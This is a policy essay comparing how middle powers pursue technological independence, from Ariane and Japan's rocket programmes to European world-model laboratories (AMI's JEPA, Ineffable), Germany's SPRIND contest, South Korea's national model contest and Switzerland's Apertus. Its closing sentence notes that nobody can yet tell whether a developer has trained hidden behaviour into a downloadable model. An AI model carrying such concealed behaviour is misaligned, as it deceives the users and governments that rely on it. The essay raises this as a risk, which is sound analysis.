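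Launches to geostationary orbit were once Ariane's main business, but Arianespace scheduled Ariane 6's first such mission for as late as 27 August 2026, to carry a European weather satellite (Boero, 2026, *Ariane 6 a enfin une date pour sa toute première mission*). The rocket's largest commercial customer is Amazon, which booked 18 flights in 2022 for a service that competes with SpaceX's Starlink. Amazon also buys launches from SpaceX, but it has good reason not to depend on a competitor for all of them. Ariane may have found a niche among customers who want a second supplier, though that market is smaller than the one it lost.

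### Japan's two rocket programmes

In 1955 Hideo Itokawa, an engineer at the University of Tokyo, fired a solid-fuel rocket 23 centimetres long. His team went on to build larger ones on a research budget. Three failures in a row in the late 1960s damaged the programme and helped a rival one run by the government, according to *NASA and the Politics of Delta Launch Vehicle Technology Transfer to Japan*. A fourth attempt failed in 1969. The fifth put Ohsumi, a 24-kilogram satellite, into orbit on 11 February 1970. Only the Soviet Union, the United States and France had previously launched satellites on their own rockets.

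The Japanese government also wanted communications satellites, which the university's rockets were much too small to carry. In July 1969 it signed an agreement with the United States, reprinted in JAXA's *The exchange of notes in concerning the Cooperation Space Exploitation*. The agreement allowed American companies to supply unclassified technology up to the level of the Thor-Delta rocket. In return, Japan promised to use the technology only for peaceful purposes, not to pass it, or any rocket made with it, to a third country without American agreement, and to run its communications satellites compatibly with Intelsat.

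Japan's new space agency, NASDA, first planned rockets of its own design. In October 1970 it chose to build the N-I, essentially an American Delta, because officials thought a purely domestic rocket would take too long. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries made the first stage under licence, according to Forsyth, a historian of the Delta.

The N-I first flew on 9 September 1975. Fifteen days later Kissinger (1975), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 306*, told American agencies that rocket technology for Japan would stay at the level of 1969 and exclude guidance. Japan would also need American approval to launch satellites for anyone else. Kissinger asked officials to work out how to tell the Japanese with the least adverse reaction. By then Japan had spent five years on the licensed design and was in a poor position to object.

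| | University programme | Licensed programme |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Own designs, solid fuel | American design, mainly liquid fuel |
| First satellite | 1970, fifteen years after the first test rocket | 1975, five years after choosing the Delta |
| Capability | 24 kg in low orbit in 1970, about 1.8 tonnes by 1997 | 130 kg in geostationary orbit in 1977, about 550 kg by the late 1980s |
| Cost | Small budgets at first, about ¥7 billion a launch by 2006 | Larger budgets and licence fees |
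| Freedom of use | No foreign permission needed | American approval for exports and for launching others' satellites |

The licensed programme was faster at what the government cared about, putting satellites into geostationary orbit, which the university's rockets never did. The university's rockets were also expensive for what they carried. By the 2000s, launching a tonne into low orbit cost roughly four times as much on the university line's last large rocket as on the H-IIA, the main rocket that grew out of the licensed programme.

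NASDA replaced the American stages one at a time, and in February 1994 it launched the H-II, a wholly Japanese design with no American licence restrictions. Japan had started again with a new design, which South Korea did not do with its reactor.

Japan was free to sell launches but did not attract buyers. An H-II launch cost about ¥19 billion, roughly twice what foreign competitors charged. Japan had also agreed in 1990, under threat of American trade sanctions, to let foreign companies bid for its operational government satellites. As a result, American manufacturers won most of the orders, and they had no particular reason to use a Japanese rocket. Japan did not launch a satellite for a paying foreign customer until 2012, when it launched one for South Korea.

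### The H3's first ten flights

The H3's developers aimed for about ¥5 billion a launch in its cheapest form, half the cost of the H-IIA. The first H3 failed in March 2023, destroying the Earth observation satellite it carried. Another failed in December 2025, and investigators believe the shock of the nose cover separating damaged the rocket (News On Japan, *H3 Rocket Lifts Off from Tanegashima Space Center*). The cheapest version flew successfully for the first time in June 2026 (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan's struggling flagship H3 rocket returns to flight*).

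Jspace News' *Japan's H3 rocket after ten flights, explained* (2026) reports that the H3 failed twice in its first ten flights. The H-IIA failed once in fifty flights, so Japan has so far given up some reliability while seeking a lower price. Like Ariane 6, the H3 is not reusable.

### Did Japan need both programmes?

It is partly true that Japan's small university programme kept its skills alive while the licensed one supplied capacity. Nissan, which had built the university's rockets, also made the H-II's solid-fuel boosters. The university's rockets also launched science missions that needed nobody's permission, including two probes to Halley's Comet in 1985 and *Hayabusa*, which brought back dust from an asteroid.

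But the H-II's main engine burned liquid hydrogen, and Mitsubishi had learned to build large rockets on the licensed N-I. Even without the university programme, Japan would probably have stopped depending on licensed technology, though perhaps later. A small programme also preserves skills only while it is funded. JAXA, the agency formed when the two programmes merged in 2003, retired the last big university rocket in 2006 because of its cost. Its smaller replacement flew six times and failed on the sixth flight, in 2022. Motors for the next version exploded in ground tests in 2023 and 2024.

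The scientists have done better than the rocket builders. In October 2026 an H3 launched a probe to the moons of Mars. The institute that began as Itokawa's group designed the probe.

### When the leader changes method

Ariane's history supports the idea that a middle power can lose a successful niche when the leader changes method, but the leader changed method twice, with opposite effects. The move to the Shuttle gave Ariane much of its market because the Shuttle was worse for commercial customers than the rockets before it. The later move to the Falcon 9 took that market away. A middle power that stays with an older method will therefore sometimes gain from the leader's experiments, but it cannot easily tell in advance whether a change will help or hurt it. When Europe committed itself to Ariane 6 in 2014, the best-known reusable launcher was still the Shuttle, which had been expensive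 and had failed to cut costs.

Europe still launches its own satellites even after losing its commercial niche, but taxpayers now cover more of a cost that foreign customers used to share. A gap between two generations of its own rocket interrupted its independent access to space in 2023 and 2024. Ariane had about three decades between its first commercial orders and its first serious competitor on price. An AI developer in a similar niche would probably have much less time.

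## European laboratories seeking a successor to language models

Several European laboratories expect that anyone who trains a language model on a fraction of the American budget will stay behind, so they are looking for another way to build capable systems. Canada made a similar choice when it developed heavy-water reactors, because American reactors needed enriched uranium, which Canada could not make. Two of the laboratories, AMI Labs in Paris and Ineffable Intelligence in London, each raised more than a billion dollars in the spring of 2026. The German government shares their reasoning and is backing ten smaller teams.

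### What language models learn from

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in existing text. Its error on each token, called the loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows quickly as p falls. Engineers often convert the average loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of that average. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

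In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes the loss as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text. He adds that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. Guessing the next word of a chemistry textbook takes some grasp of chemistry, which is probably why such a simple exercise teaches a model so much. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model learns from graded attempts at tasks.

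Language models work well partly because text is made up of tokens from a fixed list, so a model can give every possible next token a probability. It also helps that people have already written down a great deal of what they know. AMI works on problems that have no such list, such as predicting what a camera will see next. Ineffable wants to avoid relying on human writing.

### AMI Labs and JEPA

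Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, spent twelve years at Meta, where he founded its research laboratory, FAIR. He left in November 2025 to start AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence). In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The investors got a little under a quarter of the company, which was less than three months old. It had twelve employees, according to heise's *World model instead of LLM*.

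AMI builds world models, which are networks that predict what will happen next in an environment, usually after a particular action. In its founding statement, reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), the company argues that much of what cameras and other sensors record is unpredictable, so systems that try to generate all of it do not work well. For example, when a car with a camera drives past trees, nobody can predict how each leaf will move. A network that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on leaves rather than on what matters for driving, such as where a cyclist is going.

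LeCun's approach, which he began developing at Meta, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each camera frame into a list of numbers called a representation. A second network, the predictor, takes the current representation and an action, such as turning a steering wheel, and predicts the next representation. The training program then encodes the actual next frame and adjusts the networks to bring the predicted representation closer to the actual one. Because neither network has to redraw the scene, the encoder can omit details such as individual leaves.

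If the encoder gave every frame the same numbers, the predictor would always be right but the model would be useless. Researchers prevent this failure, called collapse, by adding a second term to the loss that is large unless the representations spread out evenly.

A robot can plan with such a model. The encoder turns a picture of the goal into a representation, and software searches for the series of actions whose predicted result is closest to that representation.

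### What AMI has published

The best evidence so far on AMI's approach is *H-JEPA*, published in October 2026 by Zhang, Terver and colleagues. All five authors, including LeCun, list AMI as an affiliation. A single model used for planning has to predict many small steps in a row, so its errors add up. *H-JEPA* addresses this by stacking several JEPAs, each of which predicts twice as far ahead as the one below. The top level makes a rough plan, and its first predicted state becomes the goal for the level below. This repeats down to the lowest level, which chooses the movements.

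Zhang and colleagues tested this in four simulated environments. In one, Visual AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze using pictures. They ran 50 tasks and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Levels of prediction | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 63% |

The higher levels kept the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs, as the theory predicts, because leg movements are hard to forecast far ahead. This loss of detail helped, since a rival design whose three levels shared one representation completed only a little over half as many tasks.

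The gain depended on the task. On Push-T, where the software must push a T-shaped block into place, models with three levels did badly. Zhang and colleagues think the recordings were too short, which left the three-level model with 58% of the single-level model's training data. They also trained the method on videos of real robot arms operated by people and scored it on how closely its planned path followed the human's. Without an extra training term, the encoder memorised the room, ignored the arm, and scored zero. With the term, two levels did better than one. The team has not yet tested the method on a physical robot. *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a November follow-up that worked with 30 of these trained models, points out that a bad subgoal from a high level passes errors to the levels below.

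Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, compared JEPA with language models more directly. They trained a small JEPA on pairs of captions that described the same scene, then tested whether it grouped scenes the way an image model does. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, they found the ten nearest neighbours according to the text model and according to the image model, and counted how many matched. Their model, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184, so fewer than two in ten matched. Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. On the same collection of text, the JEPA needed 42 times fewer training examples than next-token prediction to reach the same score.

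That is a large reduction in data, but few customers would pay for what the test measures. A text model and an image model can agree without either being able to write software or answer a legal question. The method also needs several descriptions of the same scene, which are rare in ordinary text.

These are small research models, and AMI has no product. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said at a conference in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). AMI's first partner is Nabla, which makes software that writes doctors' notes. AMI co-founder Alex LeBrun, who used to run Nabla, told Wired that commercial use could take years.

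A country that wanted to test such systems for safety would need new tools. Testers can read a language model's written reasoning steps, though these are an incomplete guide to what the model is doing. A JEPA plans in lists of numbers, and Zhang and colleagues had to train separate networks to turn these lists back into pictures.

### Ineffable Intelligence and learning from experience

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He left DeepMind and became a director of Ineffable Intelligence in January 2026. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5.1 billion, including the new money, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). Two American venture capital firms, Sequoia and Lightspeed, led the round. The British government's Sovereign AI Unit also invested,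 according to UKTN's *Ineffable Intelligence secures 814m seed round* (2026).

Language model developers already use reinforcement learning, but they apply it to a model first trained on a large part of what people have written. Silver wants to skip that first stage. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, who invested on behalf of Sequoia, describe an agent that learns only from the consequences of its own actions, with no pre-training or human examples.

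The approach has a good precedent in AlphaGo Zero, which Silver's team trained in 2017 entirely by having it play against itself. It won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A system that learns only from people may also struggle to go far beyond them. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can easily play millions of games. Medicine and engineering have no fixed rules or clear winner, so Ineffable would have to build artificial worlds realistic enough for a system to learn something useful, and decide what to reward in them.

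Silver's later work shows the difficulty. AlphaStar, which DeepMind built in 2019 to play the video game StarCraft II, started by imitating recordings of human players because random play taught it too little. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver had hired three colleagues from that project, so the company knows the problem well. Public information about Ineffable mostly covers its money, staff and suppliers, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether it has a solution.

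Learning from experience may also need more computing power than learning from text. Developers can download text, but they have to generate experience, and each attempt in a simulated world uses chip time.

### Models that keep learning, and models trained on models

Some of the smaller European teams are pursuing two further ideas. One is continual learning, which aims to build systems that adjust as they work. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can use what a customer tells it during a conversation but does not retain it permanently. Continuing the training does not solve this, because networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones.

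LeCun and three colleagues at New York University also developed a world model that corrects itself while planning, for example when the light changes or an object weighs less than expected, according to NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026). This is useful for a factory robot, but it would make regulation harder, because a laboratory or government institute tests a model at one moment, and a system that keeps learning might behave differently a month later.

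The other idea is to train a network on the weights of other networks instead of on text or images. Konstantin Schürholt and colleagues at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland showed in 2021 that such a network could estimate another network's accuracy from its weights alone. They later used the approach to generate new weights, which gave small image classifiers a better starting point for training. If it worked for large models, a laboratory could skip part of the expensive first stage of training. However, it would need many trained models to learn from, and the most capable ones that anyone can download come from China and the United States, so a laboratory might save compute but still depend on those countries.

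### Germany's contest for a new method

SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, wants to find out which of these ideas work. In December 2025 it announced its Next Frontier AI initiative, which aims to create at least three frontier AI laboratories in Europe, mainly through a contest with a budget of 125 million euros. SPRIND made clear in *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025) that it did not want to enter the existing race in language models.

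To enter, each team had to present an approach that promised at least a tenfold improvement on at least one important measure, such as the data or energy a system needs or its ability to keep learning. The rules in SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI* exclude gradual improvements to existing designs. In July 2026, an international jury that included veterans of leading laboratories and the chief technology officer of the German software company SAP chose ten teams from applicants in more than 30 countries.

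Of the ten teams SPRIND selected for Next Frontier AI, three are German, two British, two French, two Swiss and one Italian. Two have not made their names public. The teams are working on world models for robots, software that invents industrial hardware, analysis of live measurements from machines, automated scientific research, continual learning and training on weights. SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) describes how the funding reduces the number of teams over 24 months.

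| Stage | Teams, at most | Funding per team, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| 2 | 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| 3 | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

A team that stays in the competition to the end receives 26.5 million euros without giving up any shares. In autumn 2028, SPRIND will help each of the three winners raise up to a billion euros. It has not promised to provide that money itself, and most of it would have to come from public and private investors who have made no commitment.

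Eliminating teams in stages is a sensible way to fund research with a high failure rate. Canada, by contrast, kept paying for CANDU research for decades after engineers had proved the design. The tenfold rule is weaker than it sounds because teams only had to promise the gain and could choose how to measure it. Balestriero and LeCun's result on training data would pass easily, although it would not lead anyone to buy a product. The leaders' methods are improving too, so a system ten times as efficient as those of 2026 may be ordinary by the time the contest ends.

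### Would a richer laboratory get there first?

In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that a national strategy cannot depend on this sort of bet. Leicht calls AMI and LawZero, a Canadian non-profit that works on safe AI, "long shots". They may not find a new method, and if they do, it may not be good at the most important tasks. A frontier developer with far more compute and talent would probably find any better approach first. Leicht does not object to funding such laboratories as part of a broad portfolio, but argues that a coalition that needs its own frontier AI should spend about $500 billion over four years on the one method known to work.

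Jano Costard, who runs SPRIND's contests, argues that a laboratory that copies what the leaders did five years ago ends up five years behind, and that nobody yet knows what the next method will be. He is right that a copier starts late, but a well-funded one can stay within months of the frontier. Kimi K2.7, the Chinese model that Anthropic tested in June 2026, could find the same software flaws as Anthropic's newest model.

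A leader can also wait for someone else to find the method, then scale it up. This is easier in AI than it was with reactors, because researchers publish their results and a rich company can repeat an experiment in weeks. JEPA is already an example. On 8 October 2026, three days after the release of H-JEPA, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) presented the largest JEPA predictor to date, with 8 billion parameters. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) credited the project to AMI, but the paper lists FAIR, LeCun's old laboratory at Meta.

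Zholus and colleagues collected 23 public datasets covering 12 kinds of robot, with about 15,000 hours of video. They trained models of many sizes and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as they used more compute. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters correctly forecast the performance of models with 4 and 8 billion. In simulation, no model could push an object towards a target until its training had used about 10²² operations.

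They then gave a real robot arm a single picture of the finished task. For comparison, they ran two models from the American company Physical Intelligence that take written instructions instead.

| Model | Grasp an object | Lift it | Pick it up and place it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
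| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The comparison is rough because the models had different instructions and training. Within the JEPA family, though, the bigger model did better on everything tested. This is discouraging for a country that hopes a new method will make compute matter less.

Developers of language models can also adopt part of JEPA. In November *StepJEPA* (2026) added JEPA-style prediction to a small language model, which learned to predict a representation of its next reasoning step. After training on arithmetic problems with three to six operations, the model solved 60% of problems with eight, more than twice the score of an earlier method. If combinations like this work at scale, the leading developers can adopt the useful part of JEPA and keep everything else they have built.

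Still, Meta's record also counts against Leicht. The company had the method, the chips and LeCun himself for years, yet it put most of its effort into language models. Large laboratories can overlook a good idea because their staff, customers and investors are already committed to something else, which is also why reactor builders stayed with light water. LeCun and Silver both left rich American companies to pursue ideas they could presumably have pursued there.

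World models are also still small enough for a European laboratory to afford. At the European Commission's estimate of 20 billion euros for a site with 100,000 chips, a billion euros would buy about 5,000. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could repeat RoboJEPA's largest training run in under six hours. Zholus and colleagues think their models are close to the limit of what their present data can teach. If so, the scarce resource is recordings of machines at work, which Europe, Japan and South Korea have in their factories. AMI plans to develop its models with manufacturers, among others. Laboratories that imitate existing language models seem to have a weaker opening than AMI, because those models have already used most public text.

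Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Better methods therefore matter a great deal, as SPRIND hopes. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because people find better methods by running experiments. The 5,000 chips would need almost eight months for one run of 10²⁶ operations, and none would be free for experiments during that time. If world models grow to the size of language models, the opening for laboratories with so few chips will close.

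Johannes Otterbach, who helped set up the SPRIND contest, thinks Europe needs about thirty such laboratories rather than three. If, for illustration, each had an independent 5% chance of finding a successor to language models, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 14% with three laboratories and 79% with thirty. But the chances are not independent. If an American company finds the method first, or takes it over and scales it, all thirty lose their lead at once. Having more laboratories makes Europe less likely to miss the right idea, but does much less to stop a competitor with more money from overtaking it.

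### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea often wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Her main example is neural networks, whose essential methods researchers had worked out by the late 1980s but which ran badly on ordinary processors. Graphics chips, designed for video games, happened to be good at the arithmetic. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips. This lock-in at the level of the chip supports SPRIND's belief that the leaders may have left good ideas behind.

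Hooker's argument is less encouraging for the companies SPRIND admires, because an idea that runs badly on today's chips will look worse than it is, and its inventors will struggle to raise money. Most ideas that do get funded suit Nvidia's chips. H-JEPA and RoboJEPA both use the transformer, the type of network behind language models, and run on the same hardware. Ending the dependence on Nvidia's chips would take a different kind of chip as well as a different way of training.

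Ineffable has moved closer to American suppliers. On 16 June 2026, four days after Washington's order on Anthropic's models, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable would run on Google's data centres with Nvidia's newest chips. Nvidia is also working with Ineffable to design infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which could help Silver by giving him chips better suited to his method. These arrangements would also leave a laboratory part-owned by the British government reliant on two American companies to train and run its models.

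CANDU's most important benefit to Canada was independence from a foreign supplier, and a successful world model would give Europe only part of that. Europe would no longer depend on American models, and Washington could not switch off weights stored in Paris, but Europe would still need American chips to train the next version.

### Owners and customers

AMI's shareholders come from many countries. Sacra's *AMI Labs* names Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment office as leaders of the funding round. Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota's venture fund and Temasek, Singapore's state investor, also took part. The French state has a stake through its investment bank, Bpifrance, as do several wealthy French families. The company has offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore.

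Foreign money is not a problem in itself, and AMI could hardly have raised a billion dollars in France alone. But Otterbach wants European investors to hold majorities in such companies, because governments with small stakes usually cannot stop a sale. Brazil had the power to veto Boeing's purchase of Embraer's airliner business only because it had kept a golden share. If AMI or Ineffable succeeds, American companies will want to buy it or hire its staff, who can move more easily than an aircraft factory.

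Neither company has a large domestic customer like Ontario Hydro. Samsung and Toyota, which have invested in AMI, could also become its customers, but neither is European. SPRIND asks its teams for a plan to reach the market, and in September it started a programme to bring in industrial companies. Carmakers, hospitals and machine builders could do for a European world model what Ontario Hydro did for CANDU, but they would have to accept early versions that work less well than what they can already buy. Ontario Hydro accepted this with Douglas Point, and it had government backing.

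## National language models built by the leaders' method

Most governments that pay for a national AI model use the same training method as OpenAI and Anthropic and vary something else, such as the languages in the data, how much they publish, or how little computing power they use. South Korea has done this through a contest between companies, and Switzerland through its public universities. Both projects assume that a follower can get reasonably close to the leaders on a small part of the leaders' budget, and the best evidence for that comes from China.

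### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 did about as well on many tests as the best publicly available American models. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia chips, or about 57 days. That came to $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

V3 was cheap to train largely because it is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts that sends each token through only a few of them. It has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter for each token, the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixth of outside estimates for GPT-4.

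The $5.6 million covers only the final run. By DeepSeek's own account, it excludes earlier research and experiments, and it does not include salaries either. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Leicht calls the training costs usually quoted for Chinese models "wildly misleading", because they also leave out a developer's own coding agents and the later stages of training, which have become much more expensive since 2025.

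A country could probably reproduce DeepSeek-V3 for a few million dollars because DeepSeek published its training method, but to develop the next such model, it would have to pay for a whole laboratory.

Followers have stayed close to the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed it by about three months on average. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still Chinese and some months behind the strongest public models. The leading companies also keep some stronger models unreleased, so the full gap is larger, and outsiders can't measure it.

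### South Korea's contest

South Korea's science ministry launched its national model project in June 2025. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The ministry chose five teams, lent them chips, and planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained. The five were LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, the cloud arm of the internet company Naver, and NC AI, which belongs to a games company.

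The first round ended in January 2026 in a dispute over what counts as building a model from scratch. The head of a rival start-up accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu, because some of their parameters looked alike. Upstage opened its training records to outsiders the next day, and the accuser apologised. Parameters of that kind look similar even in unrelated models.

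Naver's model used a component with trained parameters from Alibaba's Qwen to convert images into numbers. Naver argued that this component was replaceable and that the core of the model was its own. The ministry ruled that teams could copy published designs but had to train their own parameters from scratch. It eliminated Naver for breaking that rule and NC AI for its low score.

The rule does more to protect developers' skills than their supply of models. Alibaba can't switch off parameters that Naver has already copied, and most Qwen models of that generation came with an irrevocable licence, so nobody could make a claim like the one Westinghouse made against Korea's reactors. But a team that has trained every part can replace any of them later, and it need not worry about what a foreign developer may have hidden in the parameters. Naver has since moved closer to foreign suppliers. *엔비디아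 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"…네모트론 협력 확대* (권, 2026) reported in November that Naver was building its next models with Nvidia's training data and tools.

The start-up Motif Technologies took the vacant place. In August the ministry cut the four remaining teams to three. The index scores below come from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) and measure general ability on tests run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis.

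| Team | Model | Index score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

Lee reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and was the best model from outside the United States and China. Motif was still eliminated from the contest, in which benchmarks counted for up to 40 points out of 100, experts' scores for 35 and users' scores for 25. The ministry judged that Motif did less well on usability. The gap between the first and last teams was four points on benchmarks and five points in users' scores. Some people suspected that teams had tuned their models to the tests, but Artificial Analysis found no evidence of it. Motif demanded the detailed scores and objected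 to the result, but in October LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage were still the only teams in the contest.

The ministry had a reason for this weighting, since a high-scoring model that nobody uses doesn't build an industry. But the weighting also led the project, which was created to get close to the world's best models, to eliminate the model closest to them.

### From a thousand chips to ten thousand

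The state's help was modest. Each surviving team got about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from about 768. An official quoted in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026) valued this at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team. A thousand chips running for six months provide about 4.4 million chip-hours, on a faster chip than DeepSeek used. Each team could have repeated V3's final training run with time to spare, but not run many experiments on that scale.

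By then Anthropic's Mythos, which appeared in April, had raised the target and convinced the ministry that teams of this size could not reach 95% of the frontier. In late September newspapers reported that the government might abandon the contest. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that the contest would continue and that Korea would pursue frontier AI separately. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, did not accept the explanation that the world had changed. American and Chinese models had been advancing when the contest began, Han wrote, and "what was lacking was our strategy".

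The new project pools resources instead of spreading them. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the government planned to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in return for shares. Of this, 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, and 800 billion won would buy training data. Private investors have to match the public money. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, told reporters that the companies in the contest had asked for this approach, and conceded that the eliminated teams had been stigmatised.

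The government first planned to give the new project to the contest's two winners. Bae told parliament in October that it switched to an open call because giving them ten times as many chips would have looked like favouritism, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. An opposition lawmaker put the total at 16 trillion won (about $12 billion), with 11 trillion from private investors, and asked whether companies would really be free to refuse.

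The ministry plans to name the two finalists in February 2027 and start the frontier project in March. The finalists can join it or turn their models into tools for particular industries. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, who doubts that the country needs both projects because companies and public bodies will use the better model once it exists.

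Even the larger project aims only to come close to China's best models. In an interview reported in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진* (안, 2026), Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. Ryu thinks coming close to the Chinese models would solve a great many of the country's problems.

Koreans can already download China's best models for free, and many do. According to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전*, Bae admitted in September that many workplaces used them and said the next aim was a model that people in those workplaces would choose. This again raises the question of who will buy the result, since nobody has to use K-EXAONE the way Korean network operators had to use CDMA.

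Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, with 9.4 trillion won for AI, about 85% more than in 2026. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*, reports that 4.6 trillion won of this is for the top-tier model. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the state to stop building public chatbots itself and become the first customer of Korean AI firms, so that small companies can show other buyers a record of sales. Kim Kee-eung, who heads a national AI research centre, fears that a budget devoted to catching up will leave too little for young researchers working on whatever comes next.

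### Switzerland's Apertus

ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the code, the method for assembling the data and intermediate versions saved during training, and anyone may use all of these commercially. DeepSeek and most other open-weight developers publish the finished weights but not the data.

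The team trained Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, which commercial developers have little reason to care about. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English. Training used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in a public supercomputer, so Switzerland still depended on American hardware.

The builders also tried to comply with European copyright and data protection rules. If a website's owners were asking AI companies in early 2025 not to collect its pages, the builders removed those pages even from copies made years earlier. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the non-English text. They also left about one token in fifty out of the loss calculation to keep the model from learning to recite long passages word for word.

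At its release, Apertus performed about as well as models of similar size that had come out a year or so earlier. On its team's average of several common-sense and language tests, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 67.5%, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 69.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Developers now judge models on long tasks such as repairing software, and on those Apertus does far worse than even the lowest-scoring of the four Korean models.

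Apertus's copyright rules explain little of the gap, because they removed so little text. Compute does not explain it well either. By the same rule of six operations, training the larger Apertus took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V3, which came out nine months earlier and was clearly stronger. DeepSeek had a more efficient design and more experience with the later stages of training. A model that follows copyright rules like these is probably affordable, but a team building its first large model will waste some of its compute.

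Apertus is a weaker fallback for ministries than a Chinese model they could download the same day. It is more valuable for research, because scientists who want to know why it behaves as it does can look up its training data. Courts and regulators can look it up too.

### The argument for a fallback

*Against Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 essay, makes the best case for national models. Its author used to work on the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a "BritGPT" was a poor use of taxpayers' money. The author is now less sure of that decision. The essay accepts that middle powers should keep seeking access to American frontier models first. A national laboratory would maintain a model one level below these, which would always be available if access were cut.

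The argument for a country building its own model is that it can't depend on the alternatives. Access to American models is unreliable because safety rules, fear of copying and foreign policy all create pressure to restrict it. Developers may also stop releasing open-weight models, which earn little for companies that now spend billions on training. Alibaba released its latest two Qwen models without their weights, and Meta withheld those of Muse Spark partly because the model crossed internal safety thresholds. The remaining open models come mostly from China, and nobody can yet reliably tell whether a developer has trained hidden behaviour into a model.

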